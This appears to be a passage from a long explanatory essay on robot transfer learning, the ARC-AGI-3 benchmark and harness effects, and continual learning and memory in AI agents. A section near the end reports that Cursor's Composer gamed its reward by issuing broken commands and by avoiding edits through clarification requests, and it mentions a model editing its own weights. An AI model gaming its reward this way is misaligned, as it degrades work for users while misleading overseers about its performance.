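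Watching can also teach a robot a new movement. *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (2026) describes a model trained on 45 tasks, and then also on videos of five more without any record of the robot's commands. Adding the videos nearly tripled its success rate on those five tasks, and it learned to hit a block with a hammer from video alone. Videos of a different robot helped almost as much. The passive kittens also lacked the commands behind the movements they saw, but this model had already learned from other tasks how commands and movements are related.

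Physical Intelligence tested transfer to a new body by having π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms. The model had learned folding from other robots, but no one had recorded these arms folding laundry. They are longer and heavier than the others and need a different technique. According to the news site tokenfeed, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ai and colleagues report that this matched the success rate of expert human operators controlling the same arms on their first attempts at the task.

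The company Figure tested its humanoid robot in new homes by renting 30 houses and apartments around San Francisco. The robot, run by the model Helix 2.5, had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that it completed the whole task in 56% of trials. The scoring was strict: all 13 to 15 toys had to go into the basket, for example, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure.

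Figure also tested a model that had not been pretrained on a large collection of human behaviour, and it succeeded only 9% of the time. This is unusually clear evidence of transfer, because the two models were otherwise identical, with the same design and the same training on the three chores. But 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report on the test, explains that the robot had practised all three chores elsewhere, and that only the homes and the objects in them were unfamiliar.

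A vision-language model can control a robot without any robot data if someone describes in words what each available action does. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) tested this with Qwen-3.8-27B, a general model for text and images. Models built for robots needed about 30 demonstrations of a task to match its success rate. When the researchers changed the positions and colours of the objects, the general model performed almost as well as before, while robot models trained on 50 demonstrations did clearly worse.

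One trained system can now transfer part of what it has learned to new tasks, robot bodies and homes, which no trained copy of AlphaZero could do. The results are not yet dependable enough for most jobs. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a commercial service in October, but customers still upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application.

### The teenager and the car

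In July 2026 the computer scientist Yann LeCun objected that teenagers learn to drive in a few hours but no car does. Driverless taxis already carry passengers, so his point is about how much experience a machine needs, not whether it can drive. By contrast, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, claims that AI has already passed a common-sense notion of AGI.

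An obvious reply to LeCun is that the teenager doesn't start from scratch. By sixteen, a person has been awake for roughly 80,000 hours and has spent much of that time learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A program like Dreamer starts with none of this knowledge, so it is unfair to compare its 1,400 hours of Minecraft with a few driving lessons. A fair comparison would use a program that had also learned about the world before it started the task.

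Robots with extensive pretraining do learn some things quickly. GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist, can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes a test in which researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot turned the banana sideways and swept with it. Generalist compares such a demonstration to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do.

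The machines still look inefficient when pretraining is counted, though. Generalist's previous model averaged 99% on several simple tasks, but only after the company had collected more than 500,000 hours of data, about six times the teenager's waking life. LeCun's objection therefore still holds, because machines need far more experience than people do before they can learn quickly, and the tasks they then learn quickly are much simpler than driving.

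The robot results partly fit LeCun's own proposals. Dupoux and colleagues argue that learning by acting takes too many attempts unless learning by observation first supplies a model of the world and a simpler description of the possible actions. Figure's increase from 9% to 56% is the kind of benefit they would expect from observation. They also want a machine to keep learning after release, but Helix 2.5 did not learn in the 30 homes because Figure kept its weights fixed.

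The best robot evidence for Wilson is probably the general model that controlled an arm without any robot data. Its developers had trained it on text and images, but its knowledge was broad enough to help with a physical job once someone had described the actions. However, it only matched a robot model that had seen 30 demonstrations, which is a modest achievement. And if a general intelligence should, by common sense, be able to manage in a stranger's house, a robot that fails at 44% of familiar chores does not meet that standard.

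Wilson could reply that AGI usually refers to intellectual work, which these experiments hardly test. His claim is most plausible if general intelligence means breadth, while LeCun's example is about how efficiently a system acquires a skill. The robot results support LeCun on physical skills but don't settle Wilson's claim about intellectual work. A more direct test of LeCun's objection would be to give a pretrained robot a complicated job unlike any in its training, allow it a few hours of practice, and measure how reliably it does the job alone.

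## Exploring an unfamiliar environment: the ARC-AGI-3 experiments

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of this kind for software. It puts a program into a video game unlike any it has seen and measures how efficiently the program learns to win. The games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, launched the test in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. By November another model had scored 100%, but only when the software around it kept the model's earlier reasoning.

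### Four abilities in one game

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the games work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Apart from short animations after a move, nothing changes until the player acts again. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules that the player could have learned in earlier ones.

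The designers wanted the games to require four abilities. Suppose a grid shows a blue square, some grey lines and a red outline. The player presses each key to see what it does (exploration). The first key moves the blue square left unless a grey line is in the way, so the player infers that grey lines are walls (modelling). The game doesn't explain how to win, but the red outline is the same size as the square, so the player guesses that the square belongs inside it (goal-setting). The player then plans a route and changes it if the square stops unexpectedly (planning and execution).

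The third ability is narrower than the term "goal-setting" implies. The prompt used at launch tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to find out what counts as winning but doesn't have to decide whether winning is worthwhile, so the test requires executive autonomy but not motivational autonomy.

The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". To rule out lucky wins, the designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. They exempted the first level of each game, which is easy on purpose. In a game called LS20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

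Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them. For example, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six of ten people finished all seven levels of the game vc33 and one finished none.

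### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions the agent took to complete a level with the number a fairly typical successful person took:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

The human figure comes from the person in the middle of the ranking, such as the third-best of five people who completed the level. If that person took 10 actions, an agent that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 would score 1%. In practice, the foundation stops an agent after about five times the human number of actions to save money, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. An agent can score slightly above 100% on a level by beating the human figure, but not on a whole game.

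Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

The score therefore rewards exploration much as the two-lever problem does. An agent that doubles its actions on the first level to test what everything does loses 5 percentage points. If what it learns lets it match the human figure on a fifth level it would otherwise have failed, it gains 33. The models don't have the foundation's scoring rule, so they can't calculate this trade-off exactly.

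Scoring counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can think for an hour or simulate a million moves without lowering its score.

The foundation divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and reserves another 55 for its competition. It warns that public scores are not a valid measure of progress toward AGI, and it released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human players' moves.

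### From under 1% to 38%

At launch, the semi-private scores were 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for xAI's Grok 4.20. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below Opus 4.6's score at launch.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set. The score puzzled its developers, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. They examined its attempts and reported their findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

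The foundation's harness made it hard for the model to learn in two ways. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it had to interpret the game afresh every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most the last 42 grids.

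OpenAI's developers changed both. They kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the foundation's scale.

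OpenAI uses these settings in its own products, so it had a commercial reason to prefer them, but the explanation is convincing. In the problem with two levers, one agent gained nothing from trying the second lever because it ignored the result. A model that explores a game and then loses its conclusions has a similar problem.

### Writing the rules as a program

Another approach is to have the model write what it has learned about each game's rules as a program, so that a computer can check it. In the Schema harness, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes code that predicts how those properties change after each action. The harness compares the predictions with the record of the game so far, and the model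 revises the code when they differ.

In the imaginary game above, the program might contain the rule that the first key moves the blue square one cell left unless a grey cell blocks it. If the square ever moved two cells, the comparison would reveal the error.

Once the program is accurate, the model can plan inside it. With five keys, there are 390,625 possible sequences of eight moves. A computer can try them all in the program, and the agent then needs only eight actions in the real game. A chess program plans the same way, but its developers supplied the rules, whereas here the model worked them out during play. MuZero also learned its own world model, but it needed a vast number of moves for each game.

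Schema scored 98.98% on the public set with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For both scores, it used a stronger model or setting to replay any game that had scored below 80, and kept the higher result. Keeping the better of two tries raises the score somewhat even if the second try is no better on average, but far too little to explain the gain over 13.3%.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public set | Score |
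|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Past reasoning kept and history compacted | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The weights were the same in all three rows. OPINE-World used a related idea, with one agent that plays and another that rewrites the program and looks for cases where it fails. It reached 78.4% on the public set for $1,040, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

Models may need this kind of pressure because they don't reliably test their own theories. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of the smaller model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, says in its subtitle that the model "states the rules but skips the test". The study also notes that an agent can complete a level with the wrong rule. In the imaginary game, a player might believe that any square placed in the red outline wins, and discover only on a later level that the colour matters. But testing takes extra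 actions, which lower the score, and extra notes, which fill up the model's limited context.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its past reasoning

On 3 September the foundation published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set, using two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. OpenAI had made the same two changes in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

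| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |

The runs in the table differ in two factors, thinking and memory. Raising the effort from medium to max added 24 points with the Standard harness but only 0.2 with the Provider Adapter. One explanation is that thinking and memory can partly replace each other. A model that loses its conclusions has to reach them again at every turn, which it does more reliably if it thinks harder, while a model that keeps them can manage with less thought.

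That explanation is plausible, but the percentages are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Scores are capped at 100%, so the adapter had more room to help at medium effort than at max. At every effort level, it recovered between 96% and almost 100% of the points that the Standard harness missed. Harder games would be needed to measure how much extra thinking helps a model that already remembers.

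More thinking made the whole test cheaper because Astra needed fewer actions and so fewer calls to the model. Memory reduced the cost further. Astra cost about $340 per game when it scored highest.

Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation also noticed that Astra turned the games into compact symbolic world models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state. In one game, it put the level number, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several moving parts into a single line. Schema requires a model to write its rules down formally, but Astra did something similar in a harness that doesn't require it.

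### What changed while the weights stayed fixed

The formula for a policy, a = π_w(h), assumes that the system can use its whole history h. A language model rarely gets all of it, so it is more accurate to write

a = π_w(c(h))

where c(h) is what the harness keeps of the history, including anything the model wrote along the way. Changing the harness changes c, and the same weights then produce different actions.

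How much this matters depends on whether the model can recover the lost information. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this with short artificial tasks in which a small OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, saw a fact early on and needed it later. With the full history, the model answered correctly in all 200 episodes. When the harness had deleted the fact, the model still answered correctly in all 200 if it could look the fact up again. If it couldn't, it answered correctly in 15, about what it would get by guessing among the ten possible answers. A model from another company showed the same contrast.

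In ARC-AGI-3, a player can often look at an object again, but it must infer much of what it needs to know from several earlier moves. Repeating those moves uses up actions and may be impossible once the level has changed.

Lencevicius also tried to separate the effects of the adapter's features by changing one at a time. He ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games where the gap between the two harnesses was already known to be large.

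| What happens to old turns | Model invited to take notes | Past reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

With summaries and notes but none of its past reasoning, the model got most of the way to the adapter's score. Removing the invitation to make notes lowered the score by 27 points, and restoring the past reasoning more than made up for the loss. This suggests that how the model keeps its conclusions matters less than whether it keeps them.

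Lencevicius makes clear that the exact figures are unreliable. Each average comes from one run of each game, and two runs of the same game with the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. In the third row, the counted run of one game scored 18, but an earlier run scored 71, which would raise the row's average from 36.3 to 49.7. Summaries probably help even allowing for this much noise, but the results may be too noisy to separate the contribution of notes from that of reasoning.

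The foundation's own runs of the same model on all 25 public games also fit an explanation based on memory. With the Standard harness, the model completed 83% of the early levels it reached but only 58% of those from the fourth onward. With the adapter, it completed 94% and 84%. However, part of this pattern arises simply because a run ends at the first level the model fails.

### Does the credit belong to the harness or the model?

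Astra's 99.9% score needed both a model that could work out the rules and a harness that let it remember them. Constantin (2026) credited the harness alone in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness clearly contributed, since the same weights scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness. But GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% under those conditions, and the 55-point gain came mainly from the new model. Even when OpenAI gave Sol the equivalent of Astra's adapter, it scored only 38.3%, on easier games.

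The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had worried about a different kind of harness, one that contains human knowledge of the games. In their early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers who had studied three other public games. On the game BP35, it scored zero with or without the harness. The designers concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses measure the intelligence of the people who built them, and kept these harnesses off the official leaderboard.

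The Provider Adapter doesn't have this problem, because it preserves the model's reasoning and adds no strategy. Schema is harder to classify, because writing down the rules, testing them and planning with them is good advice for almost any unfamiliar situation, but its designers still had to give that advice. The foundation expected the best general ideas of this kind to move from harnesses into models, and Astra's symbolic notes suggest that this one has begun to do so.

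The foundation thinks developers had probably trained earlier models on many puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence was that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning without being told it. A model trained on thousands of invented games could similarly do well on ARC-AGI-3 partly by recognising familiar kinds of rules. The semi-private games are hidden and differ from the public ones, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

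Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed Astra's use of symbolic world models. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AGI, had argued for such models for nearly a decade and called their appearance in an OpenAI system "extraordinarily vindicating". He thought the main unknown was how robust the ability is. He did not accept the score as proof of AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, where nothing checks the answer. He also regretted that outsiders knew so little about how Astra works. The adapter doesn't give them more insight, because they can't read the reasoning it preserves.

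Other experiments have compared a model using a whole harness with the same model alone. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on a series of ARC-AGI-3 games. The model completed 25.8% of the levels by itself and 65.8% with a harness called prime-agent. The second figure was the same when the researchers wiped the harness's memory between tasks, so the improvement came from how the harness changed the model's play within each game, not from anything saved from earlier games.

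The foundation's competition adds evidence from much smaller systems. Competitors had to use open-weight models on a single graphics processor, without internet access, and finish within nine hours. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's leaderboard, which uses hidden games. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that skipped its tests in the other study. Its harness has the model test each theory with a short series of actions and record confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful scripts in files. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games or give the agent a learned method of exploration.

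He attributes the result to many complementary choices, including how the agent keeps records, how its weights fit into limited memory and how its developers trained it beforehand, and finds that no single component was decisive. A less successful experiment that Lencevicius describes is consistent with this. A competitor added features to another harness one at a time and found that almost none improved the score by more than chance. If each component helps only when the others are present, testing them one at a time will tend to underestimate all of them.

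Researchers also disagree about which ability holds agents back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) draws on work on the competition to argue that performance depends on perception, not planning. The foundation's paper had concluded that perception is not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on a game in the usual format once it had the right strategy. Both could be right about the systems they studied, since a large commercial model may read a grid of numbers well enough while a compressed model running on a single processor may not.

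The figures the foundation released on 4 December, summarised in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), show that the gap between harnesses has persisted in newer models. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100%.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
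| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads when models can rely only on their own notes. That ranking may measure how well a model writes notes for itself as much as how well it explores. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

### What turn-based games leave untested

The designers made the games turn-based to test reasoning rather than reflexes, so players can think for as long as they like before each move. Many real situations limit that time. The Uber test car in Tempe had about six seconds between detecting the pedestrian and hitting her, and a system that reasoned for as long as Astra does before each move could not have reacted in time.

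The games are also repeatable. The foundation checks each one by replaying a recorded series of actions and confirming that the result is the same. One trial can therefore be enough to show what an action does in a given situation. In the hospital example, the treatment only changed the odds of recovery, so treating a single patient would show almost nothing about whether it works. An agent there would have to plan many trials and allow for chance, which ARC-AGI-3 hardly requires.

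Exploration in the games is safe. A mistake wastes some actions or, in LS20, loses one of three lives, and some games let the player undo a move. Pressing every key to see what happens is therefore a sensible way to begin. The same approach would be dangerous when learning to run a power station, where an agent would have to judge which experiments were too risky to try.

Each game also has a clear definition of success, which the player learns by completing a level. Most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons have one too, and Marcus's doubts concern work that lacks one. For example, someone who investigates why a company is losing customers may never find out whether their answer was right, and may have to decide partway through that the original question was the wrong one.

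The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. ARC-AGI-3 requires less, since its designers expect a person to finish a game within about 20 minutes. They also made each game different, so an agent can get a perfect score without remembering anything from earlier games.

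## Memory and learning after deployment

Most jobs reward experience. For example, the maintainers of METR's code were helped by their experience with it when they made repairs. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, an agent can forget one game completely and do just as well in the next. An agent can benefit from experience on the job only if it stores what it learns.

### Three places to keep experience

Suppose an agent answers questions about a product database that stores the prices of electronics in cents and all other prices in dollars. Nobody has told the agent this, and it finds out when a pair of headphones appears to cost $4,999. The agent could keep this discovery in its context, in an external data store or in its weights.

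The context is the text that the model processes before each response. The price of the headphones is already there, so the model doesn't need to do anything to keep it. But the whole text has to be processed again every time. If the record of the model's work is 50,000 words long, answering 200 more questions means processing at least 10 million words, although providers reduce the computation by saving and reusing part of it. The context also has a maximum length. When the text exceeds it, the harness has to delete or summarise some of it, and the agent may lose conclusions it needs, as in ARC-AGI-3.

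An external store is a collection of notes, files or programs outside the model. For example, the agent might write the note "electronics prices are in cents", and the harness later searches the store and copies whatever looks relevant into the context. The store can grow almost without limit, but only what the search returns reaches the model. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found that old and new experiences compete for the limited space in the context, so an agent can have the right note and still not use it. Notes can also be wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may store its own untested reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts.

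A training program stores the discovery in the weights by making small changes to many of the network's numbers. The model then treats electronics prices as cents without a reminder, and its answers take no more computation than before. The extra work comes earlier, in collecting examples, running the training and checking that nothing else got worse. If the shop later switches to dollars, nobody can find and delete the fact in the network as they could with a note.

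*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents in professional jobs, covers all these kinds of learning with one formula. In the notation used so far, it is

(new w, new s) = U(w, s, e)

where e is the new experience, s is everything the agent keeps outside the weights, and U is the procedure that updates both. Most of today's agents change only s.

### Why new training erases old skills

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the new sums, it rapidly lost the old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the current examples, and that loss doesn't include earlier ones. Skills share weights, so training may change weights that an old skill needs.

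In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. After the network has learned the old task, the method records each weight's value, w*, and estimates its importance, F. The estimate, known as Fisher information, measures how much the network's predictions on the old task would change if that weight changed slightly. The network then learns the new task with the loss

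L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) × [F₁(w₁ − w₁*)² + F₂(w₂ − w₂*)² + …]

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task. The rest is a penalty that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with a stronger pull on weights that are important to the old task. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

A toy network has two weights, both equal to 1 after training on the old task. The first has an importance of 10 and the second an importance of 0.1. The new task needs the two weights to add up to 4, and its loss is half the square of the shortfall.

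| | w₁ | w₂ | Added loss on old task | Loss on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary training | 2 | 2 | 5.05 | 0 |
| With the penalty (λ = 1) | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training moves both weights equally, because either one helps with the new task. With the penalty, training barely moves the first weight and instead moves the second, which the old task hardly used.

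The method depends on having some weights that matter little to earlier tasks. If both weights had an importance of 10, the loss on the new task would fall only from 2 to about 1.4. Each further task adds more constraints on the weights, so after a long series few weights are free to change.

Developers can also mix old examples into the new training, which is called rehearsal. Repeating all the old data would take a lot of computation, so *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) describes a way to maintain a handful of examples that have nearly the same effect on training as all the data so far. The method beat the competing methods on average across five text classification datasets, but classifying text is a much narrower task than keeping a general model up to date. Another approach is to leave the original weights fixed and train a small group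 of extra weights for each new task.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn anything new. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta gave a network thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Although the tasks did not get harder, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a network with no hidden layers would achieve.

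Part of the explanation is that the network's units, which each combine several inputs into one output, change during training. A new network starts with small random weights, so its units respond to many different patterns. After long training, some units output zero for every input. Training then has no effect on them, because small changes to their weights don't change the output. Other units come to duplicate each other, and large weights slow further learning.

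The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps supplying fresh units. It scores each unit by a running average of

size of its output × total size of its outgoing weights

A low score means the unit contributes little to the rest of the network. The method regularly replaces a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units. At a rate of one in 10,000 per training step, a layer of 1,000 units gets one replacement every ten steps. The new unit has random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's predictions. The method also protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn throughout the experiments.

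Continual backpropagation doesn't stop ordinary training from overwriting the units that remain. Also in 2024, Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood proposed a method meant to reduce both this overwriting and the loss of the ability to learn. It changes useful units less and adds random variation to the others. Researchers later tested continual backpropagation and two similar remedies in a continuous video game with no separate tasks. None did well, so there are probably other obstacles to continual learning.

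### Measuring improvement from one task to the next

The database with prices in cents and dollars comes from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026), which tests learning across tasks. An agent answers 40 questions about the database and may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

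The other five tasks are repairing one codebase, tracking radio transmitters, forecasting furniture sales, estimating patients' survival and playing poker against an opponent with a weakness. The six tasks contain 301 problems in total. Each task has a pattern that an agent can discover only by working on the task. For example, a transmitter may be silent for many scans, and only an agent that remembers it will keep its channel marked as taken.

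A strong model may score well without learning anything, so the researchers also run every agent with its memory wiped before each problem. They then calculate

gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If an agent needs 12 of its 15 queries without memory and 3 with it, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The maximum reward is 1, so its gain is 0.6 out of a possible 0.8, or 75%.

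The table gives some of the published gains, with 95% confidence intervals, alongside those on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard in late November.

| How the agent remembers | Model | Gain in June | Gain in November | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which compacts its history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 24.1% | $39 |
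| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% | $18 |
| Its own notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Its own notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 15.6% | $14 |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.7% | $63 |

The best agents achieved about a quarter of the improvement available to them. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It clearly worked better than ACE, the most expensive system they tested. But Mem0 gained about as much as the full history did with the same model, and most of the intervals overlap. The leaderboard lists no model released after the spring of 2026, so newer models may do better.

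Agents often kept wrong early beliefs about the database even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They learned almost nothing from the patient studies, where misleading correlations caused the same trouble as in the hospital's records. After a change, such as the new table names, ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first problem but more on later ones, so they adapted to each new situation but carried little over from the previous one.

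An agent can learn from earlier tasks only if they are relevant to later ones, so *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses linked series of tasks in programming, research and reasoning, in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions or evidence. It compares these with ordinary series, in which earlier work may not be reusable. Differences between memory designs were clear only in the linked series. In the ordinary series and on separate test problems, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse.

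On the linked programming tasks, Shu and colleagues report an accuracy of 66.7% on the first pass and 64.6% on the second, so there is no sign that repetition helped. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much memory contributed, because that requires a comparison with the same agent without memory. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which arranges 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields, agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in order, but the benefit varied greatly between models and fields.

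### A faster start but rarely a better finish

In November, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, looked at which stages of a task benefit from memory. They gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of every agent kept its conversation and files between problems, and another started afresh each time. They scored solutions from 0 to 100.

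The copies with memory led by an average of 24 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished substantially better with memory, by 7.6 points, while two newer and stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished slightly worse. The agents with memory produced their first working solution sooner, and it was usually better. When the researchers subtracted this head start, none of the five models still had an advantage, so memory had not made them better at improving a solution.

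They also tested whether the content of notes matters. Before each problem, an agent received notes from earlier problems in the same series, notes from an unrelated series, or none. Relevant notes improved the first solution for three of the four models but slowed their progress afterwards. Final scores were similar with either kind of note, except that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with relevant notes. In one run, very specific notes led Sonnet to keep using a weaker kind of forecasting model.

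Most of these comparisons rest on one run of each copy, and a series of five half-hour problems gives an agent little to remember. Current agents also struggle with longer projects. The *Continual Learning Exam* contains 120 professional jobs, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the jobs, even with feedback and a second try.

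### Systems whose weights change in use

A few companies do update the weights of models that people are using. The software company Cursor's Tab tool suggests a programmer's next edit, and the company trains the tool's model by reinforcement learning on whether users accept the suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting the next round of data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

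*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. The company turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for unexpected damage and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

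Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been excluding failed commands from the training data, so Composer began to issue broken commands to avoid a bad reward on tasks it would probably have failed. Later it avoided risky edits by asking users to clarify their requests, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both problems and corrected the reward. A system that updated itself without human oversight might have kept getting worse at its job while its measured reward went up.

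These updates are very different from an employee's memory of a project. Cursor pools the responses of many users and gives everyone the same new weights. The weights stay fixed between releases, and people choose the reward and the tests.

A November experiment removed people from more of the process. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to mathematics problems and let it edit its own weights with short programs. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning and test it on practice problems. The model's main fault was getting stuck, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space.

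In the best of eight sessions, the model's edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. In five sessions it withdrew its edit after testing. Smaller models from the same family either changed nothing or broke themselves, and one model's accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. The result shows that a model can fix a flaw in its own behavior. But each session started from the original weights, so the improvements didn't build on one another, and the model didn't gain new knowledge from its work.

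### Do the weights have to change?

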